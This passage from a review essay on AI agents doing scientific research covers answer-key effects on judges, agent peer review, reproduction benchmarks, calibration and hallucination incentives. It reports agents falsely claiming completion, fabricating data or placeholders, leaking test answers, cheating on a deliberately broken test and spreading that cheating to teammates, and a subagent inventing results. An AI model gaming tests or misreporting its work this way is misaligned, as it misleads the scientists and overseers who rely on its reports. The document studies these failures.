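When Opus saw only the question and the answer, its verdicts matched the truth 84.9% of the time. It accepted 23.0% of the answers, and 20.4% were correct, so about 66% agreement would be expected by chance. Correcting for this, Han and colleagues report a kappa of 0.557, compared with 0.982 when Opus had the computed answer. The higher kappa is weak evidence of scientific judgment, because Opus then only had to compare two values.

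The retrieved passages barely helped, raising kappa to 0.576. Eight passages are too few to determine a median over hundreds of papers. On questions that compared materials or asked about trends over time, Opus without the key did no better than chance. It also had trouble with numbers from a single paper, accepting 35% of the wrong answers without the passages and 30% with them. A solar cell paper may report the efficiency of its best cell alongside those of several control cells, and an answer that gives the wrong cell's efficiency sounds as plausible as the correct one.

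Wrong answers from the database were the hardest to catch. In one of the six set-ups, the answering model could write queries in SQL, a database language, and 52.6% of its answers were right, far more than in any other set-up. Without the answer key, Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong database answers, but only 6% to 11% of the wrong answers from text search. The database answers may have looked more like the output of a proper calculation.

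Showing Opus the queries and their results cut false acceptance from 46.6% to 26.0%. It could then detect that a query had computed a mean instead of a median, or had mixed pure tin cells with tin–lead ones. But it also rejected more of the correct answers (24.2%). The reported rates imply that about 76% of the database answers it accepted were correct, up from about 67%. An agent that could rerun a corrected query might do much better, but Han and colleagues did not test one.

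An accurate average can hide a judge's errors on individual answers. With the retrieved passages, Opus estimated the overall accuracy of the answers at 20.8%, very close to the true 20.4%. But it rejected a third of the right answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled because wrong answers were much more common.

### Right answers, faulty reasoning and wrong keys

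An answer key makes judging easy, but Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found a problem with giving one to every checker. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each attempted the same 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Physicists and AI models then looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements without knowing who had made each label. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step.

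Yeadon and colleagues then tested eight other checkers, using models from the small Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5. Each checker had to say whether a solution contained an error. Its score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions it flagged and the share of sound ones it passed, so guessing gives 50%. The checkers averaged 63.7% without the key and 79.6% with it.

Most of that gain came from comparing final answers. With the key, the checkers caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. Their detection rate fell by 8 points on the 24 solutions that had a right answer but a false step, a change small enough to be chance. A rule that only compares each solution's answer with the key and flags any mismatch would score 88.8% on the same set, better than the average checker.

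In most of the 24 cases, the false step didn't affect the answer, because the model corrected it later or made it in a side remark or an irrelevant calculation. The model reached the right answer by an invalid argument in only two cases. One of these questions asked how a mute on a violin's bridge changes certain parameters of the sound. The model argued that an amplitude would fall, but the question was about a frequency. Its answer, "down", was still correct because the frequency also falls. Two cases out of 237 are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a scientist who applied the same argument to another instrument could easily get a wrong result.

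A wrong answer key impaired checking far more. Yeadon and colleagues took 82 of the solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the checkers that the wrong answer was known to be correct. The checkers flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than with the true key and 39 points less often than with no key. Fable 5 flagged 83% of them without a key and 19% with the wrong one. In 177 cases, a checker without a key had identified the exact first error. The checkers passed 98 of those cases when given the wrong key and two when given the true one.

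Conversely, when sound solutions came with a false key that contradicted them, the flagging rate rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the checker marked a step in the derivation as wrong instead of the conclusion, reporting a fault in correct physics to explain the mismatch.

This can happen with ordinary tests, since 16 of the 99 questions that the team examined closely had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. Such errors also affect calibration scores computed against those answer keys. If a model reproduces the mistaken answer, a checker with the key has a strong reason to approve the reasoning. Research usually has no answer key, but an expected result from an earlier paper or a supervisor's prediction could have a similar influence. This is a guess, because the experiment used only answers presented as certainly correct.

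The checkers' performance without an answer key is better evidence of whether models can check reasoning. Fable 5 flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and passed 96% of the sound ones, while Qwen3-32B did barely better than guessing. A strong model can therefore help check solutions, although it misses about a quarter of the faulty ones.

### Running the work instead of reading it

Checking improved most clearly when the checker could get evidence that was not in the author's text. The largest example comes from the November 2026 preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*, by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks, with code and data, and reviewed one another's work. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models. Most studies were about small language models, so another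 agent could test a result by running code.

One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Its referees, who saw only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, where the authors had disclosed the limitation. The referees could recognize a suspect topic but could hardly tell whether the authors had dealt with it.

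Testing the referees' criticisms made them much more useful. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. A text-only review can thus be a good source of things to test, but a poor basis for a verdict. The counts do not show how many errors the referees missed, and the agents often shared a model family and therefore its blind spots.

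Agents found some errors just by reading the code. When the referees were unavailable, the agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program's verifier looked up the answer key, one prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent inspected its own submission, found leaked test answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

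*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an audit by Luo and colleagues in which the auditor looked for faults such as leaked data and results selected after the fact. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript and 81.5% of the time when it also had files from the research process.

However, mechanical consistency checks can also miss fabrications, some of which a model can find by judging whether the result makes sense. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) describes software that traced every number in a report back to a results file and a run log. The software flagged all 49 reports in which the three disagreed, but passed all 25 in which the same false result appeared in all three. A model auditor from a different company than the model that wrote the work flagged 23 of these 25 and identified the actual fault in 21.

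That judgment depends on knowing what the work was supposed to do. In another of Dong's experiments, the auditor read programs that each carried out one step of a scientific calculation, reading each program eight times. When the task description began with the whole research problem, the auditor flagged 87.7% of the defective programs but also 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because a single step did not solve the entire problem. When the description named the step as the task, it flagged 72.8% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones.

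Neither code nor careful instructions can ensure that a model draws the right conclusion from a correct number. In the 936-agent project, 552 abstracts reported no significant effect, and 68% of them presented this as proof that no effect existed. A small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real effect, and rerunning the script would give the same number without correcting the mistaken conclusion.

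## Agents that report success without checking their own research

An agent doing long computational research may spend hours or days writing code, starting simulations and reading their output, and nobody reruns its work along the way. It has to decide for itself whether each step was sound and whether the work is finished. In mathematics, a proof checker could verify both, but a simulation of an antenna or an analysis of gene activity usually runs to the end and prints numbers whether or not they are meaningful.

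### Mistakes, missing checks, false claims and invented data

GPT-6 Astra made an honest mistake, meaning an error in work it really did, in the October 2026 reproduction test PaperBenchX. The task, which 黄 describes, was to simulate eight small phone antennas that must work at the same time without interfering with one another. Astra took 187 turns and nearly three hours. Both of its simulations settled on stable answers, and some of the results met the requirements. But one critical dimension that Astra had entered in its parameter file was never applied to the simulated structure, so the results were for the wrong antenna.

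A check is missing when the agent skips a test that its own work made necessary. In the same benchmark, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash compared three antenna designs and noticed that a port, the point where the signal enters, faced the wrong way. It corrected the port after its last complete run and submitted the new version without rerunning the whole procedure. It had also left out a square in a formula. The submission scored 13.2%, with zero for scientific validation. Astra had run the version it submitted, but the two faults overlap, since comparing the simulated structure with the paper would have exposed Astra's error too.

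Agents sometimes claim completion or success that their own output doesn't support. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes agents that reported a validated hypothesis when the average prediction error was exactly zero. Real predictions are almost never perfect, so an error of zero usually means that something is broken.

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers. Some agents filled the required files with fabricated data. Others noticed that a simulation was wrong and replaced it with a made-up formula that gave plausible values. "Fabricated" here means that no experiment or calculation produced the values, and implies nothing about the agents' intent.

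These failures need different remedies. Rerunning the code from the start exposes a missing check and some invented data, but it would not have helped with Astra's antenna, because the same wrong structure would give the same numbers. A false claim of completion is the easiest to deal with, since a user can inspect the files instead of relying on the agent's message.

### What a claim of completion is worth

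*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents claim to be finished when they are not. It gave twelve models 97 tasks from chemistry, materials science and biology, each with fixed data and a list of files to deliver. In one task, the agent receives 18 microscope images of cells closing a wound. It must measure the gap in each image, compute how fast the cells in two groups moved, test whether the groups differ, and submit a script, two tables, two plots and a report. A submission passes only if it meets every requirement.

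Ten of the models worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, which gave 970 comparable runs. Of these, 849 failed. In 641 of the failures (75.5%), the agent's last message still contained wording that claimed completion. The same was true of 90.1% of the runs that passed.

An agent that claims completion is checking its own work, so the earlier formula for a weak checker applies, with a false acceptance rate of 75.5%. Of all runs, 12.5% passed, compared with 14.5% of those in which the agent claimed completion, so a scientist learns almost nothing from the claim about whether a run passed.

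Many of the 641 claims were nearly true, because a run failed if it missed a single requirement. A search for wording also can't distinguish "everything is complete" from "the analysis is complete except for one figure". But 61.2% of the runs that scored below 50 out of 100 also claimed completion, which is harder to excuse.

Error messages did not indicate failure either. At least one tool error occurred in 94.2% of the passing runs and 80.7% of the failing ones. This makes sense because an agent can see from an error message that something needs fixing, whereas a wrong dimension in a simulation produces no message.

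The highest pass rate was 20.6%, which GPT-5.6 Sol reached in OpenAI's Codex harness and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol's average score was 87.9 out of 100. An agent can average that score and still fail most tasks. If a task had 12 equally weighted requirements and an agent had an independent 88% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 12 in only 22% of tasks. An agent that rechecked the requirements before submitting could gain a lot from small repairs.

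Independent slips do not explain every result. In electrochemistry, the best average score was 94.9, but no system passed any of the six tasks. In analytical chemistry, one system passed one of the 23 tasks and the others passed none. Either the agents kept missing the same requirements, or the grading required something the instructions did not make clear. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the criteria that needed interpretation. In analytical chemistry, 95% of failed submissions fell short on such criteria, compared with 43% in quantum chemistry, where Grok 4.6 passed 60% of the tasks. The near-zero pass rates are therefore poor evidence of how well the agents do chemistry.

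### Reproducing published studies

The same problem appears on a larger scale in biology. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the raw data from 20 published studies and told them which analyses to carry out. Agents had up to 24 hours per study, and on average took 6.8 hours and cost $43. Software then compared their results with 138 published ones, such as tables of genes whose activity had changed.

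In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, reproducing an average of 48% of each study's results closely enough to keep their main biological meaning. Kimi K3 reached 47%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reproduced none. Some mismatches may come from errors in the original papers. The agents did worst on large datasets, averaging 10% on studies with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data.

GPT-5.5 read the record of every attempt and labelled what had gone wrong. Stopping too early was twice as common among the worst attempts as among all attempts, and only one of the 65 best attempts did so. This label includes declaring the work complete before all the files existed. Synthetic or placeholder values were also more common among the worst attempts, even though agents had instructions to disclose every skipped step, substitution and failed command. This second label covers both openly marked and concealed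 placeholders, so it does not show how many agents hid a failure.

Claude Opus 5 lost points through errors that it would have caught by checking its files against the list of required outputs, which takes no knowledge of biology. In three studies it delivered files in the wrong format, in one case using its own column names instead of the required ones. It came seventh with 41%. Without those three studies, it would have come second with 45.5%, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 45.8%.

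The physics test shows that wrong work can look finished. In March 2026 the best system, GPT-5.3-Codex in the Codex harness, scored 92% for following the instructions, 78% for understanding the method, 43% for correct code and 21% for matching the reference data. No system scored above 90% on all the criteria in any task. In one nuclear physics task, the agent should have solved equations in which the particles of a nucleus jointly create the field they move in, but it solved a simpler equation for a single particle in a fixed field. The program ran, and agents in this test tended to treat the absence of an error message as a sign that the work was correct.

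PaperBenchX tested more recent models. Its developer, UniPat AI, explains in *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) that each agent must return a package others can run, and a clean rerun regenerates the evidence for scoring. According to 黄, GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 of the 93 experiments, two versions of Claude Fable reproduced 12 and 11, and Claude Opus 5 reproduced seven. For 70 experiments, none of the ten systems succeeded. The systems averaged more than 60% on both building and running the model, but about 43% on scientific validation, which measures whether the results support the paper's conclusion.

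| Work to reproduce or complete | Date | Best system | Condition for success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 physics papers | March 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Above 90% on every criterion | 0% of tasks |
| 20 biology studies | August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Main biological meaning preserved | 48% of results |
| 97 scientific workflows | August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 | Every requirement met | 20.6% of tasks |
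| 93 computational experiments | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Score above 90% | 14% of tasks |

The rows do not form a trend because their tasks and success criteria differ. Results on *scBench-Long* (2026), a test on single-cell data, fall in the same range. The best of its 17 model-harness combinations passed 16 of 63 runs.

### Six days on an open question

In all these tests, someone had already chosen the question and usually the method. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left the method to the agent. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build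 an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes materially less accurate on new data.

Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own computation, additional credits for running experiments, and access to the web. It could delegate narrower jobs to subagents, which are other copies of a model. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

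The agents completed the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The paper on the alarm received the lower score. Its agent abandoned six approaches within the first 14 hours, then argued that the model's internal signals could not provide a better alarm. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap".

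Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring faults. The agents had poor judgment about what publishable research requires, and drew conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial data. They responded uncreatively to problems in the research design, mostly by adding caveats. They did not backtrack effectively from dead ends. They managed their resources badly, leaving more than half of the $3,000 unspent in both runs. They also drifted from their instructions. The agent studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without review.

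Each agent had a subagent that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it on the conference's form, so a lack of checking cannot explain this outcome. In fifteen rounds the subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents narrowed their claims in response but kept the same approach. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. The subagent had no good paper to judge, so it is unclear whether it would ever accept one, but its verdict was right in this case.

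The agents also reported their results fairly honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers, and the agents dropped attractive claims when later experiments contradicted them. When a replication seemed to overturn the main finding about the alarm, the agent checked the statistics and found an error in the replication.

This is a marked change from the older systems that Trehan and Chopra studied. They tried to turn four machine learning ideas into papers using six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, with Claude Code writing the programs. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper accepted by Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors.

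Trehan and Chopra list six faults: reverting to defaults from the training data, simplifying the method when the code became difficult, losing track of earlier decisions, declaring success despite obvious failure, knowing too little about the field, and designing weak experiments. In one attempt, the baseline, the standard method that the new idea had to beat, performed 95% below its published level. The system went ahead with the comparison, although beating a broken baseline would not show that the new idea improved on the standard method. People had to tone down the claims even in the accepted paper.

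Like the agent's paper on the alarm, that paper reported a negative result. Its method for detecting attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards failed. The system then looked for the reason and found that well-trained chatbots refuse harmful requests in nearly identical words, which the method treated as a sign that the request was harmless. An explanation like this is much more useful to other researchers than a list of failed attempts.

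Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers in the Kirgis study knew they were grading AI-written work, and because they had answered the same questions themselves, they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon undergo runaway self-improvement. However, the unspent budgets and extra pages are recorded facts that don't depend on anyone's research preferences.

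### Whether teams police themselves

A team of agents could in principle catch what a single agent misses, and the Kirgis study provides some evidence for this. Five times, a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and each time the lead agent, which had explicit instructions to double-check its subagents' work, discovered it before it reached the final paper. This is encouraging, although the people who read the logs could have overlooked a false result that the lead agent also missed.

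Teams without a designated checker may behave much worse. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied reward hacking, which means satisfying a scoring rule while defeating its purpose. Agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed this test or by reporting the test, or they could cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

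Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they could not have been copying one another. Vaid traced the cheating to a sentence in the teams' instructions, under which any code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence and an empty record, 30 out of 68 cheated, so working in a team had little to do with the first-round cheating.

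Later experiments showed that cheating also spreads between agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These were programming problems with a deliberately broken test, so the percentages do not transfer to research, but the conditions are similar. Research agents often work towards a visible target, such as a benchmark score or a significance threshold, and they read one another's logs and code to build on earlier work. If one agent reaches the target by leaking test answers into its training data, the next may treat this as an accepted method.

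The two studies suggest that being able to see one another's work is not enough to make agents police their teammates. The lead agent that caught false results had been assigned to check them, while Vaid's agents were all trying to get their own code accepted and had no reason to object to a teammate's cheating. Forbidding cheating is not enough either. Vaid's instructions forbade it, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that models sometimes ignore such instructions even while citing them in their reasoning.

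### What newer models and better harnesses change

A reasonable objection is that all this evidence reflects the limits of the particular models and software tested. Several of the models were already out of date when the results appeared. In the Kirgis study, a bug in OpenClaw, the open-source harness, forced the session to restart 14 times in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost accumulated context each time. Before the experiment, eight of twelve collaborators thought a better harness might make up for a failure, and three more were sure it would.

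Kirgis and colleagues tested the objection by repeating the work on the alarm with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness for its models. The new agent clearly chose better data, finding a real dataset in which the conditions had changed instead of relying almost entirely on artificial changes. But it again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no new contribution. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

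In trial runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 produced poorer literature reviews and much worse writing, but the underlying faults were the same. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to read the logs of those trials and improve the harness. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to address the main problems.

The other tests show similarly partial gains. Qiu and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex in two harnesses. It scored 34% overall in Codex and 28.5% in the open-source OpenCode, but did not reproduce a whole paper in either. In PaperBenchX, GPT-6 Astra and the Fable models completed nearly twice as many experiments as Opus 5, so newer or larger models help. Working longer does not reliably help. Astra averaged about 349 turns per task and Fable 5.1 about 113, but their average scores were almost the same (59.1% and 58.2%). 黄 attributes some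 of the extra turns to repeated attempts, recovery from faults and long calculations with wrong settings.

Some faults look easy to fix with a better harness, which could rerun everything in a clean environment and compare the files with the list of requirements before accepting a submission. This would have caught the problem with Opus 5's column names and forced DeepSeek to run its corrected antenna. PaperBenchX and FrontierChallenge ran such checks only for scoring, so they do not show how much an agent would improve if it received the results in time to act on them.

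A harness is less useful against a wrong equation that runs without errors, or an agent that responds to sound criticism by adding another caveat. The papers in the Kirgis study mostly lacked the exaggerated claims that Trehan and Chopra saw in 2025, but one reviewer found the papers so heavily hedged that the results were hard to make out. Newer models may explain the decline in exaggerated claims, but so could the instructions and the repeated reviews.

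Nobody has yet repeated the six-day experiment with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. They will need special access to Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately limited the public version's abilities in frontier AI research, so a failure by that version would be hard to interpret.

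## What calibrated confidence means and why training can work against it

A paper as heavily hedged as those from the six-day experiment doesn't help a reader decide what to recheck first. A percentage beside each claim is more useful, as long as it is calibrated: about 90% of the statements to which a model gives 90% confidence should be true, and about 60% of those to which it gives 60%. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, write the condition as

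Pr(correct | confidence = t) = t, for every t from 0 to 1.

If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Rain on one such day doesn't prove the forecast wrong, so a test of calibration needs many statements that someone can check.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence each time and gets 40 right. Its confidence is 50 percentage points too high. When confidence varies, evaluators sort the answers into groups with similar stated confidence, often ten, and compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is

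RMS error = √( Σ (n / N) × (c − a)² ),

where the sum runs over the groups, n is the number of answers in a group, N the total number, c the group's average confidence and a its share of right answers. Here all 100 answers fall into one group, so the error is √(0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.5, or 50%.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the sizes of the gaps without squaring them, and also gives 0.5 here. The two measures differ when the gaps vary in size between groups. If the model answered another 100 questions at 60% confidence and got 60 right, its ECE would fall to 0.25 but its RMS error only to 0.35, because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

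The model could have achieved a perfect calibration score on the first 100 questions by stating 40% confidence every time, even though it got 60 of them wrong. Calibration therefore doesn't measure accuracy. A constant 40% also wouldn't help anyone find the 40 right answers. For that, the model must rank its answers by giving right ones higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance.

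A model can also rank its answers well and still be badly calibrated. If it states 99% confidence for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but if half the answers are wrong, its average confidence is 48.5 points too high. This is fairly easy to correct with enough checked answers, at least for questions of the same kind, by replacing each stated figure with the share of answers at that figure that were right. However, this correction cannot create a ranking that the original figures lack.

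The decision to abstain, or answer "I don't know", depends on how serious a mistake would be as well as on confidence. A chemist might accept a guess with a 60% chance of being right about which solvent to try first, but not about whether a mixture will explode. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may express low confidence and still answer, because it is biased towards giving some response. Even a calibrated model can hallucinate, which means presenting a plausible falsehood as fact.

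### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in option B. Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because the same answer can take many forms. If a model gives 45% to "1.5" and 45% to "3/2", its confidence in the number is 90%, but each probability alone understates it by half.

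Reasoning causes a further problem because, by the time a model writes its final answer, its reasoning has usually settled on that answer. The final tokens are then very likely whether or not the reasoning is sound. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured this effect in a small open-weight model after training it to reason. The model got 63% of its answers right, but its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36. They still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other method in that comparison, with an AUROC of 0.72. Token probabilities can therefore help in choosing which answers to recheck, even when they shouldn't be read as the chance that an answer is right.

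Asking the model for a percentage is simpler, and it works with any model and any claim, including one that takes a paragraph to state. But the model generates the percentage as text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the model's token probabilities. Hu and colleagues describe a similar mismatch. A model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat that figure correctly, but when it generates flips itself, the probabilities it samples from don't match the 70%.

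Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and take the share of matching answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief.

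Checking whether a model's answers agree doesn't catch a mistake that the model repeats. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It replied 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, so at least five replies gave the same wrong number. This is the problem of shared blind spots again, within a single model. Repetition also multiplies the time and compute needed, which is trivial for a question about a birthday but not for an analysis that takes an agent seven hours.

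### Confidence in a measured value

For a measured quantity such as the conductivity of the heated plate, a range is a more natural way to express confidence than a percentage. Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value, and a handful of ranges is not enough to measure it. Even if a source of 95% ranges is perfectly calibrated, there is about an 8% chance that three or more of its ranges in a set of 20 will miss the true value, which would look like coverage of 85% or worse.

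Coverage is also easy to manipulate. A model could give an absurdly wide range 19 times out of 20 and a deliberately wrong one the other time, and its coverage would be exactly 95%. The interval score prevents this by penalizing width as well as misses. For a 95% range it is

score = width + 40 × distance by which the range misses the true value,

and lower is better. The factor of 40 makes an honest range the best strategy. Raising the upper end of a range by a small amount d always adds d to the width, but saves 40d if the true value lies well above the range. This is worthwhile as long as the chance of that exceeds 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same holds at the lower end, so the best range leaves out 2.5% on each side and covers the other 95%.

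The table applies the score to the plate, whose true conductivity was 0.70 watts per metre per kelvin. Widths and misses are on a log10 scale, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same in either direction.

| Stated range | Width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.07 to 7.0 | 2.000 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.80 to 1.75 | 0.340 | 0.058 | 2.66 |
| 1.15 to 1.25 | 0.036 | 0.216 | 8.66 |

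GPT-6 Astra gave the range in the top row, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the range from 0.80 to 1.75. Opus would have scored better with a range spanning a factor of 100, even though such a range gives almost no information about the material. A narrow range that misses the true value scores worst. One score of 8.66 outweighs more than 300 scores of 0.025. Since a few bad misses can dominate an average, it makes sense to report coverage alongside it.

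### Why guessing pays

Training could make a model's stated confidence match how often it is right, but the way developers usually grade models does little to reward this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, is the best-known statement of this argument. The argument has four premises.

- Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, leaves it with plausible errors.
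- Most influential tests give no credit for "I don't know".
- Under such grading, a guess always has a higher expected score than an abstention.
- Developers choose models and training methods partly by their test scores.

The premise about pretraining holds even if the training text contains no errors. Nobody can infer a missing birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model that has learned how people write about birthdays will supply a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version by using the model as a classifier that accepts any statement to which the model gives a high enough probability. Apart from small corrections, the model's rate of false statements is at least twice this classifier's error rate. If true and false birthdays are impossible to tell apart, both the classifier and the model will often be wrong.

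"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a simple estimate of a pretrained model's minimum error rate on arbitrary facts, based on the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The estimate comes from a statistical method of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of items seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen.

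Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance instead, but the tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

If a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer or an abstention scores zero, a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever p is above zero, even for a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will get the higher score, and a developer who chooses by score will prefer it.

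*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy even though it made almost four times as many errors.

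When the instructions stated that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. It attempted about 62 percentage points more of the questions, but its accuracy rose by about 6 points. Only around 9% of the extra guesses were right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors in four frontier models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table gives the results from February 2026, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

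| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors from three of the models and a third from Opus 4.5. That is a clear improvement for most purposes, but accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason not to adopt the check.

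The premise about developers' choices has the least support. The tables show that guessing raises scores, but neither version of the paper shows that any particular model guesses because its developers pursued higher scores. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer 63% of the questions, is evidence that a company can resist the pressure for higher scores. The argument is stronger when the right-or-wrong grade is itself the reward during training, because the model then learns directly from it.

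### Making wrong answers cost something

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore gains points on average only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, and 0.9 to a penalty of 9.

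Some exams, such as earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the main AI benchmarks to do the same, not just special tests for hallucination, and to state the penalty in each question. Stating the penalty lets a single model do best under every scoring rule by adjusting how many questions it answers. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does best under some rules and a bolder one under others.

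Frontier models did not do well at this in the February 2026 test. They abstained more often as the stated penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Stating the penalty is of limited help when a model overestimates its chance of being right. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

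### Objections to the argument and to calibration scores

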